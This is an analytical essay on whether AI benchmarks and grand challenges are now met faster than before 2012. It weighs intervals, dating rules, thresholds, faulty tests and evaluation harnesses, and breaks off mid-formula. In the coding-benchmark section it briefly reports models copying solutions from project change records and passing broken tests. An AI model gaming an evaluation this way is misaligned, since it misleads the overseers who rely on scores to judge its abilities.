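# Shrinking intervals between posing and meeting AI goals since 2012

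## The claim that AI goals are now met faster

Many researchers and journalists hold that the interval between posing an artificial intelligence (AI) goal and meeting it has shrunk a great deal since 2012, when deep learning took hold. A goal is a stated task with some way of telling whether an AI system has done it. It may be a grand challenge, such as beating the world chess champion, or a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. AI researchers have measured themselves against such goals since the 1950s.

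The mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer could play chess, but no machine beat a reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov 47 years later, in 1997. In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best system at the time scored about 5%. Epoch had warned that some of the problems might take AI decades to solve. Fourteen months after the release, Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the ceiling for it to distinguish between them, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a news report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

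Forecasts for chess, by contrast, had been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world champion within ten years (Muehlhauser 2016), but it took forty.

Journalists describe progress in mathematics as a whole in much the same way. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* begins five years ago, when OpenAI's researchers celebrated a system that scored 55% on a grade-school arithmetic test, compared with 60% for children aged nine to twelve. It ends with OpenAI announcing solutions to several hundred open research problems. For language tasks, the evidence usually given is a widely copied chart of benchmark scores. Contextual AI redrew the chart in 2023, and it still showed AI systems beating newer benchmarks faster than older ones.

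### Why 2012

Deep learning is a way for a computer to learn a task from examples. The computer passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the computer compares its output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples, without anyone writing rules for what, say, a cat looks like. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, wrote its procedure for searching through possible moves, and chess experts helped them tune its formula for judging positions.

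The ideas behind deep learning were decades old by 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They had trained it on about 1.2 million labelled pictures, using graphics processors built for video games. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry (an answer counted as right if the true label was among a program's five guesses). Within a few years most researchers in image recognition had switched to deep learning, as had most in speech, translation and game-playing.

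The year 2012 is a natural place to divide the record because the field changed its tools then. But comparing the two periods makes it hard to tell why they differ. The money, researchers and computing power devoted to AI also increased sharply after 2012, partly because deep learning worked, and the comparison combines the effects of all these changes.

### From an interval to a yearly rate

Forecasters convert the intervals between posing and meeting goals into yearly rates. A goal's yearly rate is the chance that, if it is still unmet at the start of a year, some system meets it during that year. In the simplest case this chance is the same number, p, every year. Let m be the average wait in years, counting the year in which the goal is met. The first year always counts, and with probability 1 − p the goal is still unmet at the end of it. The average wait from then on is again m, because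 the yearly chance hasn't changed. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. A yearly rate of 10% means an average wait of ten years, and a rate of 2% means fifty.

The time taken to meet a goal varies widely around the average. If each open goal has a 10% chance of being met in any given year, one in ten is met in its first year, about 35% are still open after ten years, and 12% after twenty.

The formula can be run backwards to estimate a rate from an interval, but a single interval pins down the rate very poorly because it is one draw from that wide spread. For the two goals above, the interval of 47 years suggests a yearly rate of about 2%. A year is too coarse a unit for the mathematics benchmark, but its interval of fourteen months suggests a chance of about 7% a month, which compounds to 59% over a year. The change from 2% to 59% would be enormous if these estimates were reliable.

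If fifty goals, old and new, each had the same unchanging 5% chance of being met in any year, we would expect systems to meet about three of them within fourteen months and leave four or five open after 47 years. A writer who picked one goal from each group would have a contrast as striking as the one between chess and mathematics. The longer interval would have to belong to the older goal, since nothing posed in 2025 has been open for 47 years. The contrast between chess and mathematics therefore illustrates the claim that AI goals are now met faster, but it is almost worthless as evidence.

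Forecasters can use many past goals to calculate a base rate, the yearly rate at which goals of a given class were met, and take it as the starting estimate for a new goal. If twenty past goals were open for a combined 400 years, including the years so far for those still unmet, and AI systems met sixteen of them, the base rate is 16 divided by 400, or 4% a year. The main difficulty is choosing the class, because board games, language benchmarks and open problems in mathematics may have quite different rates, and a new goal can resemble more than one of them.

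### Why forecasters of general AI look at old goals

General AI, roughly a system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, is itself an old goal, but there are no past cases from which to estimate how long it takes to reach. For a long time forecasters relied on judgment, with poor results. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970, as Muehlhauser reports, Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% within 20 to 50 years, so about 59% expected them by 2022.

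Muehlhauser's findings only partly support the view that AI forecasters have always promised too much and still do. Optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and afterwards few experts talked of human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. Some of the best-known predictions also look milder in context. The surviving forecasts are not a fair sample either, since about 70% come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

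A base rate instead uses what happened to past goals, regardless of what anyone expected of them. Open Philanthropy later published a similar forecast of general AI, which started from how much time, research labour and computing the field had already used without success and ignored opinions about how close the field was. Such an estimate is meant as a starting point that other evidence can then change.

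Past AI goals may be a poor guide to when general AI will arrive, as chess illustrates. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, early AI researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have got to the core of human intellect. Had they been right, general AI would have arrived in 1997, when Deep Blue met the chess goal, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Forecasting general AI from goals like this one assumes that the larger goal follows the same pattern as the smaller ones, only more slowly, and the record of the smaller goals cannot confirm that assumption.

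### Shorter intervals, their cause, and the forecaster's rate

People who say that AI goals are now met faster may be claiming any of three things: that intervals have become shorter, that deep learning made them shorter, or that the yearly rate in a forecast should therefore change over time. These claims often appear in one sentence, but evidence for the first is not evidence for the other two, as an example with invented numbers shows.

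Intervals between posing and meeting AI goals can shorten even if progress doesn't speed up. In a hypothetical example, the frontier, meaning the best performance of any AI system at a given date, rises by 10 points a year on a scale of ability both before and after 2012. Before 2012 people set goals 200 points beyond the frontier, and afterwards they set them 20 points beyond it, so the interval falls from twenty years to two. Deep learning contributes nothing to the shorter intervals in this example, because the frontier rises at the same rate throughout.

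Something like this may well happen in practice. In Mint's account of mathematics, OpenAI's models passed the grade-school test in 2023, and the company then moved on to the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and after that to problems from high-school competitions. Each new test was only a little harder than the last. Tests spaced this closely produce short intervals if models are improving at all, although these models did improve a great deal in five years.

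Even where progress did speed up, deep learning might not be the cause. Faster hardware improved chess programs for decades without it, and computing kept getting cheaper after 2012. Deep learning does seem to have made the extra computing useful on so many tasks, since a network generally improves with more examples and more computation. The two causes therefore seem to have worked together, and a list of dates cannot show how much each contributed.

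Even if deep learning did shorten intervals, forecasters need a yearly rate that changes over time only if the rise is still going on. If the rate was 2% before 2012, jumped to 10% when researchers adopted deep learning, and has stayed there since, a forecaster in 2026 should drop the old goals from the class and use a constant 10%. That gives a new goal a 41% chance of being met within five years. If the rate also jumped after 2012 but is still rising, from 10% this year by five percentage points every year, the five-year chance is 68%.

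A rate measured on benchmarks may also not apply to other kinds of goals. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messier work of real jobs, because testers need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed. He points to figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, where systems manage far shorter tasks than benchmark trends would suggest. His evidence is limited to the few companies that publish such figures, and he makes little use of Anthropic's, which he finds less detailed. Still, if he is even partly right, a yearly rate could be correct for benchmarks, and rising, but wrong for general AI.

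A reader who looks only at the dates could also underestimate progress. If people set harder goals at the same pace as systems improve, intervals stay flat even though a goal of any fixed difficulty has become much more likely to be met in a given year.

### Four explanations of short recent intervals

Recent intervals may be short because AI is progressing faster. People may also be posing goals closer to what systems can already do, or judges may be accepting results that earlier judges would have rejected. Finally, the intervals may look short because the slow goals of recent years are still unmet, and so are missing from any list of met goals.

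Each of these explanations could account for short intervals on its own, and several may apply to OpenAI's announcement of October 2026. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company's agents, running on an unreleased model, solved at least 372 such problems within weeks. Mathematicians had posed the problems long before, and many had defeated experts for decades, so they were not set just beyond what AI could already do. This is evidence for faster progress. But the company gave its agents about 4,000 problems and has released no data on the ones they failed to solve. Taken alone, the 372 suggest that AI now solves open problems within weeks, although roughly nine in ten of the whole set remained open. Only 127 of the solutions come with computer code that guarantees their logic, and counting only those lowers the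 success rate from about 9% to about 3%.

A better-controlled count gives a similar figure. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, fixed a list of 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems the same budget of $300 a problem. Because they chose the problems in advance, the results include failures as well as successes. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that had completed FrontierMath Tier 4, solved two. A survey of only the goals already met would include those two, with intervals of a few weeks from the benchmark's release, and omit the other 66, whose intervals may run to months or many decades.

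The explanations lead to different forecasts. If progress is faster, that is a reason to raise the yearly rate for any new goal, including a distant one. If goals are now nearer, a high rate is justified only for tasks close to the frontier when they are posed, and general AI, which researchers have pursued since the 1950s, was hardly such a task. If standards have loosened, the high rate applies to the looser version of a goal, and the forecaster has to say which version the forecast concerns. If the count comes too early, the rate is too high, and the correction is to include the years that unmet goals have already been open.

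## When a goal counts as posed and as met

The intervals for chess (47 years) and research mathematics (14 months) depend on which dates are chosen for posing and meeting the goal. Counting from Simon's 1957 forecast instead of Shannon's 1950 description shortens the chess interval to 40 years. The end date could also be February 1996, when Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match, instead of May 1997, when it won the rematch. The chess interval is decades long under any of these choices, but a difference of a few months substantially changes the interval for a goal met in about a year.

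Old and new goals therefore need the same dating rule. A workable rule is to count a goal as posed when someone publishes a version that others can check, and as met when a system first reaches a stated threshold under stated conditions.

When a goal counts as posed often depends on whether anyone could check that it had been met. Simon also predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Chess had rules and a reigning champion, so anyone could check his chess forecast. Nobody had agreed on what makes a theorem important, so under the rule the theorem goal had no starting date until someone supplied a test. The open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom collected come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Each was checkable once he had published it, because a proof or a disproof would settle it. The two that GPT-6 Astra solved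 had therefore counted as posed for decades. Solving a given share of all 68 is a separate goal, which dates only from 1 September 2026, when Epoch announced the benchmark, according to its index page *AI in math*.

The rule favours short intervals for recent goals because it counts a goal as posed only once a benchmark exists. Researchers wanted computers to prove theorems and write software long before anyone built a benchmark for either. Counting from the ambition instead would be worse, since an ambition like "do mathematics" has no clear finish.

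### Four common thresholds

Researchers usually count a goal as met when an AI system reaches the score of an average person, the score of an expert, a fixed score such as 50%, or saturation.

The first is less definite than it sounds. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and must work out the aim of each game by trying moves, and they are scored on how few moves they need compared with people. Humans can solve all the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Yet OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Both claims can be right, because ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public but set the baseline for each level at the median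 number of moves among only those who completed it. A system scoring 60% would beat the average tester and still fall well short of the baseline.

Expert level can be even harder to define. A typical problem in FrontierMath Tier 4 takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The set covers most of modern mathematics, so presumably no single mathematician would do well on all of it. "Expert level" would then have to mean the combined score of a group of specialists.

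Saturation depends on the test as much as on the systems. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a test item's power to tell systems apart as d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the best systems. The function φ peaks when the two are equal and falls on either side. The variable z, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the item has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. An item is useless if every system solves it, if none does, or if all of them have seen the answer. A benchmark saturates when most of its items have become useless, which can happen at a score of 98% or, if the test is faulty, at 80%.

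### FrontierMath Tier 4 under three thresholds

Tier 4 shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* includes the date 1 July 2025 in the name of the original set. Epoch published two of the 50 problems and scored models on the other 48. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check against the stored answer. The best score at the release was about 5%. xAI's Grok 4 solved one problem (2%) that month, although network and server errors spoiled eight of its 48 attempts.

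In November 2025, before the problems changed, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the chunks of text in which a model reads and writes) because more and more of them were running out. Scores also depended on the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. It scored 13% on each run, or 17% if solving a problem in either run counts.

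GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, a record at the time, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. For May 2026, AgentWiki's *Frontier Math* lists 48% for Google's "AI co-mathematician", a system that coordinates AI agents on a problem. This wiki page relies on newsletters, so the figure is weaker evidence than Epoch's own results. The page also lists 19% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own.

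On 11 May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, and that it believed most of these errors were real (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The corrected set came out on 12 June. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems had been faulty; Epoch repaired twelve and removed seven, leaving 43 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed much the same, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the lead at 88%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

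| Threshold | First reached | Problem set | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | by May 2026 | original | about 10 months |
| 50% | June 2026 | corrected | about 11 months |
| 95% | September 2026 | corrected | about 14 months |

The three intervals correspond to yearly rates of about 72%, 68% and 59%. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in any rate estimated from a single interval.

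The middle row is the doubtful one, because the best score passed 50% when Epoch replaced the test. A system that solved every sound problem but got no credit on the 19 faulty ones would have scored about 62% on the original set. So 95% may have been out of reach for any system, and 50% would have required solving about four-fifths of the sound problems. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% by solving 18 problems. If all 18 were among the 31 sound ones, it had solved 58% of those some time before the official score passed 50%. The rise from 48% to 88% in about a month therefore came partly from a better model and partly from a better test. Without the errors, systems would probably have reached 50% sooner.

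The same errors may have misled Epoch about what AI could do. In October 2025 it pooled its runs of different models and found that 57% of FrontierMath's problems had been solved in at least one run. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* argued that even unlimited retries would probably not take the share past 70%. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, we would expect a ceiling a little under 70% however good the models were.

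### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Coding benchmarks show errors in both directions, sometimes in the same test. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 tasks that engineers screened from a larger set. In each task, a system gets a real bug report from an open-source project and has to fix the bug. The system passes if its code satisfies hidden tests that came with the project's own fix.

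By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. For example, one fix had to include a function named get_annotation, and correct code that used another name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.

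The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full 500, so a system that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score, 80.9%, was already close to that. A goal of 90% might never have been met, because of the flawed tasks rather than the pace of AI.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raised the scores. The bug reports and their fixes are public, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they remembered of the tasks. All three could reproduce some original fixes or exact details of the problem statements. Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required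 an option that the task didn't mention, and the model recalled that option from a project's release notes. The final percentage can't show how much faulty tests lowered it or how much leaked answers raised it.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review checked by a researcher judged 27.4% of them broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken. An independent audit, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

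These shares are hard to reconcile with a pass rate of 80.3% unless systems passed some of the broken tasks. Some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. At least part of the rise over those eight months may therefore be spurious, and an interval that ends at 80% on this benchmark is probably too short.

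One way to check for leaks is to write new items. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. On a version that OpenAI built with flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, according to OpenAI. The new flaws may simply have been harder, so the fall doesn't prove that the older ones had leaked. A similar check on FrontierMath's Tier 4 found no sign of a leak. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 private problems with their solutions, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those, against 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back.

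### The software around the model

Even a sound test with no leaks can give the same model different scores depending on the software around it, called a harness. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The harness shows the model the state of the game, passes its moves back, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In July 2026, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with a summary of earlier play, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider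 Adapter, works in much the same way as OpenAI's modified version. With it, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

Journalists and companies often omitted this distinction. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW had printed the comparison without the caveat. OpenAI's launch table also puts the two numbers side by side, with a footnote about the settings. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol's 7.8%.

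The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under it. The argument for the Provider Adapter is that the human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next, so wiping the model's reasoning gives it a handicap that they didn't have. Applied mechanically, the dating rule leaves the goal open, because ARC Prize posed it with the Standard harness and Astra hasn't saturated the benchmark under those conditions. A forecaster who accepts the Provider Adapter has a different goal, which Astra met within six months of the benchmark's release.

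### The ability behind the score

A more basic objection is that a benchmark is only a proxy for some wider ability, so a system can meet the benchmark without meeting the goal people had in mind. On an Epoch AI podcast in May 2026, Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch, gave the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. He said that if he had been told in 2020 that AI would solve such questions, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy than had followed by the time systems scored 50%. He made a similar point about GDPval, a collection of office tasks that OpenAI had presented as an early indicator of automation. Systems did well on it, but little of this showed in productivity statistics.

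His colleague Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, replied that scores do generalise to tasks like those in the test. Unless its developers cheated, a model that does well on GPQA will also do well on similar self-contained science questions. GDPval's tasks are self-contained too, since the worker receives the necessary documents and hands back a file. Burnham finds that systems have become much better at such work over the past year, but he thinks people were wrong to expect this to automate whole jobs.

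Adamczewski's answer was that nobody can say exactly which tasks count as similar. For example, the same institute produced two mathematics benchmarks, FrontierMath Tier 4 and a set of Erdős problems, and within days of each other Astra scored 97.6% on the first and 3% on the second. A reader who saw only the Tier 4 result might well have expected a higher score on the Erdős problems. But every Tier 4 problem has an answer that its author already knew, while the Erdős problems ask for a proof that no one had found.

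Burnham's reply seems right as far as it goes, and it helps with dating the goals. Meeting Tier 4 means that a system can solve very hard problems with known answers, and the interval of about fourteen months applies to that goal. The wider goal of doing research mathematics as well as mathematicians do has not been met, so its interval has not ended.

### Looser standards or more explicit ones

Some people doubt the recent intervals because they suspect that testers now accept results they would once have rejected, and some of the evidence fits. Epoch raised its token limit tenfold, ARC Prize added a more generous harness, and the lax tests in SWE-bench Pro passed unfinished work. People also rarely compete under the same conditions now. Deep Blue and Kasparov played the same games under the same clock, but no group of mathematicians is known to have sat the whole of Tier 4.

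The older standards weren't obviously strict, though. Deep Blue won its six-game match in 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5, and IBM then retired the machine without granting a rematch. A tester today would want many more games before calling one player the stronger. IBM had also organised the match, so companies announcing their own success is nothing new. Burnham recalled on the Epoch AI podcast that around 2019 it often wasn't clear whether benchmark scores correlated with anything.

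Testers now state their conditions in far more detail. Epoch publishes a versioned changelog, and it re-graded old answers in January 2026 after finding two faulty Tier 4 problems. OpenAI withdrew its support for two benchmarks on which its own models had been scoring well. Adamczewski and Bloom accept only a proof that a computer can check. Someone checked SWE-bench Pro and found that about 30% of it is broken, but few people checked earlier tests as thoroughly. The known errors are concentrated in the benchmarks that people have examined most closely, so they are weak evidence that standards have fallen.

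## How long goals took before and after 2012

We date old and new goals by the same rule so that we can compare how long each took. The twenty goals below include those usually cited as evidence of faster progress, but also some that systems met quickly before 2012 and some that took years afterwards.

### Board games

The longest intervals are all for board games. The 47-year interval for chess starts with *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), in which Shannon conceded that a chess program might have no practical use but hoped it would open the way to more significant problems of a similar kind. According to Peterson (1997), the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 in 1980 for the first program to defeat a world champion in a regulation match. Counted from that offer, the interval is 17 years. A smaller Fredkin prize, for a program as strong as an international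 master, went to the students who built Deep Blue's predecessor in 1989, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. That easier goal took about nine years.

A stricter threshold, superhuman play, would lengthen the interval to 56 years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the best program's rating passed the highest human rating.

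The first checkers program ran in 1951, and a program called Chinook took the world title 43 years later, in 1994. These dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), which warns that its data are somewhat unreliable. Chinook won the title without beating the champion, Marion Tinsley, who had cancer and withdrew after six drawn games. Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, told Peterson in 1997 that his team could solve checkers completely, given the time and resources. *Checkmate for checkers* (Geller, 2007) reported ten years later that the team had a program nobody could beat.

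Go took even longer than chess. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968. The strongest program in 1997 was still far from championship level. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a deep learning system from Google's DeepMind, won a five-game match against Lee Sedol by taking the first three games, as Morris (2016) reported in *Google’s Go Computer Beats Top-Ranked Human*. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. The goal was therefore set before 2012 but met with deep learning, a tool of the later period. In StarCraft, a real-time strategy video game, AI took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts (2020).

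### Short intervals before 2012

Engineers met some goals quickly without deep learning. In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered a little over seven miles of the roughly 140-mile course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a new 132-mile course, and Stanford's won. That was 19 months after the first race and more than two and a half years after DARPA briefed competitors in early 2003.

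Netflix offered $1 million in October 2006 to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. A team first passed 10% in June 2009, 32 months later, mainly by blending hundreds of statistical models, a few of them small neural networks. Progress was fastest in the first year, after which the best entry was 8.4% better than Netflix's software. After two years, the best entry was 9.4% better.

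The ImageNet contest spans the two periods. It began in 2010, when the best entry had an error rate of 28.2%. In 2015 a deep network reached 4.5%, beating the 5.1% of a person who had trained for the task, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Researchers set this human threshold only after the contest had been running for several years.

### Benchmarks since 2012

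Most of the short intervals after 2012 come from language benchmarks. Stanford researchers released SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, in June 2016. By January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft were giving the exact expected answer slightly more often than people, who gave it 82.3% of the time. GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, followed in 2018. Its designers thought it was beyond the methods of the day, but it saturated within a year, according to *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). A system beat the human baseline on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, after about eighteen months, according to the designers of a later benchmark, cited by Esposito and Zhang.

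Several goals from the same years took much longer. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) dates the first results on VQA, which tests whether a system can answer questions about photographs, to October 2015. By 2022 the best system scored 84.3%, against about 80% for people, as Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports. That was about seven years after the first results, or five after the harder second version of 2017. HellaSwag, which asks a system to choose the sensible continuation of a short passage, came out in May 2019. OpenAI's GPT-4 came within half a point of the human score of 95.6% in March 2023.

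MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects, came out in September 2020. In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0%, just above an estimate of 89.8% for human experts. The model answered each question 32 times and, where enough of its answers agreed, gave the most common one. With a single answer to each question it scored 83.7%, so whether the goal was met in 2023 depends on the testing method.

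ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, took five years to beat. François Chollet published it in November 2019, and over roughly the next four years plain language models' scores rose from zero to about 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%, above ARC Prize's target of 85%, though with more computing than the prize rules allowed. ARC Prize had launched its contest only that June, so the interval is six months if counted from then. The successor, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and by February 2026 systems had passed the average human tester's score of 60%.

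GPQA, a science benchmark, dates from late 2023. OpenAI's o1 beat the experts' score of about 70% ten months later, in September 2024. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a chart from the International AI Safety Report on which scores take fifteen months to climb from 33% to 70%. On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham argued that GPQA was "only really saturated" two years after its creation. His colleague Adamczewski was building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a system must recreate an existing program without seeing its code. He said the best models could already do many of its early tasks before he had released it.

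### Twenty goals compared

The table assigns each goal to a period by the date it was posed. For goals still open in October 2026, the interval runs up to that month.

| Goal | Threshold | Posed | Met | Interval | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beat the world champion | 1950 | 1997 | 47 years | Shannon; Peterson |
| Perfect chess | never lose | 1950 | open | 76 years so far | Shannon; Peterson |
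| Checkers | match the world champion | 1951 | 1994 | 43 years | AI Impacts |
| Go | beat the top-ranked player | 1968 | 2017 | 49 years | Grace |
| Perfect checkers | never lose | by 1997 | 2007 | 10 years or more | Peterson; Geller |
| Desert driving | finish the course | March 2004 | Oct. 2005 | 19 months | DARPA |
| Film ratings | 10% better than Netflix | Oct. 2006 | June 2009 | 32 months | Netflix |
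| ImageNet | 5.1% error (trained person) | 2010 | 2015 | 5 years | AI Impacts |
| VQA | human baseline, about 80% | 2015 | by 2022 | about 7 years | Ott and colleagues; Stanford HAI |
| SQuAD | human exact-match score | June 2016 | Jan. 2018 | 19 months | Stanford |
| GLUE | saturation | 2018 | 2019 | about 12 months | Kiela and colleagues |
| HellaSwag | within a point of people | May 2019 | March 2023 | 46 months | OpenAI |
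| SuperGLUE | human baseline | 2019 | by early 2021 | about 18 months | Esposito and Zhang |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 85% | Nov. 2019 | Dec. 2024 | 61 months | ARC Prize |
| MMLU | expert estimate, 89.8% | Sept. 2020 | Dec. 2023 | 39 months | Google |
| GPQA | expert score, about 70% | Nov. 2023 | Sept. 2024 | 10 months | Epoch AI; OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | average tester, 60% | March 2025 | by Feb. 2026 | 11 months | ARC Prize |
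| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 95% | July 2025 | Sept. 2026 | 14 months | QbitAI; OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3 | saturation, Standard harness | March 2026 | open | 7 months so far | ARC Prize |
| FrontierMath Erdős | saturation | Sept. 2026 | open | 1 month so far | Adamczewski and Bloom |

Short intervals are more common after 2012. Of the ten later goals that systems have met, six took less than two years, compared with one of the seven earlier ones. The median interval fell from ten years to about a year and a half. If the seven short intervals were distributed at random among the seventeen goals met, six or more would be in the later group about 8% of the time.

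The yearly rates differ even more. Systems met seven of the eight earlier goals, which were open for a combined 235 years, a rate of about 3% a year. They met ten of the twelve later goals, which were open for a combined 27 years, a rate of about 32% a year when calculated month by month, as for FrontierMath.

But this contrast depends almost entirely on the board games. Without them, three earlier goals remain (desert driving, film ratings and ImageNet), and their rate is about 28% a year, close to that of the later goals. Three cases are too few to show that nothing changed, and two of them are in the table because they are known for being quick. Chess and Go are famous partly because they took so long. Anyone compiling such a list already knows how long each goal took, and can make the contrast almost any size by choosing which goals to include.

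The goals also differ in kind. A chess program had to beat the best player in the world, while a SuperGLUE system had to do better than ordinary people hired online. If goals were grouped by the date they were met rather than posed, Go, which took 49 years, would fall in the later period. Researchers also posed far more goals after 2012, so there would be more short intervals even if the yearly rate of meeting goals had stayed the same.

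### The chart that spread the claim

The chart by Kiela and colleagues is also a selection of well-known goals. They drew it in 2021 to introduce Dynabench, a platform on which people write test items that the best current model gets wrong. They open their paper by claiming that machines used to take decades to surpass estimated human performance on a benchmark and now routinely do so within a few years.

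Benchmarks use different scoring rules, so the chart puts them all on one scale. For a score X, a human score H and a starting score S, which is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, the rescaled score is

(X − H) / |S − H|.

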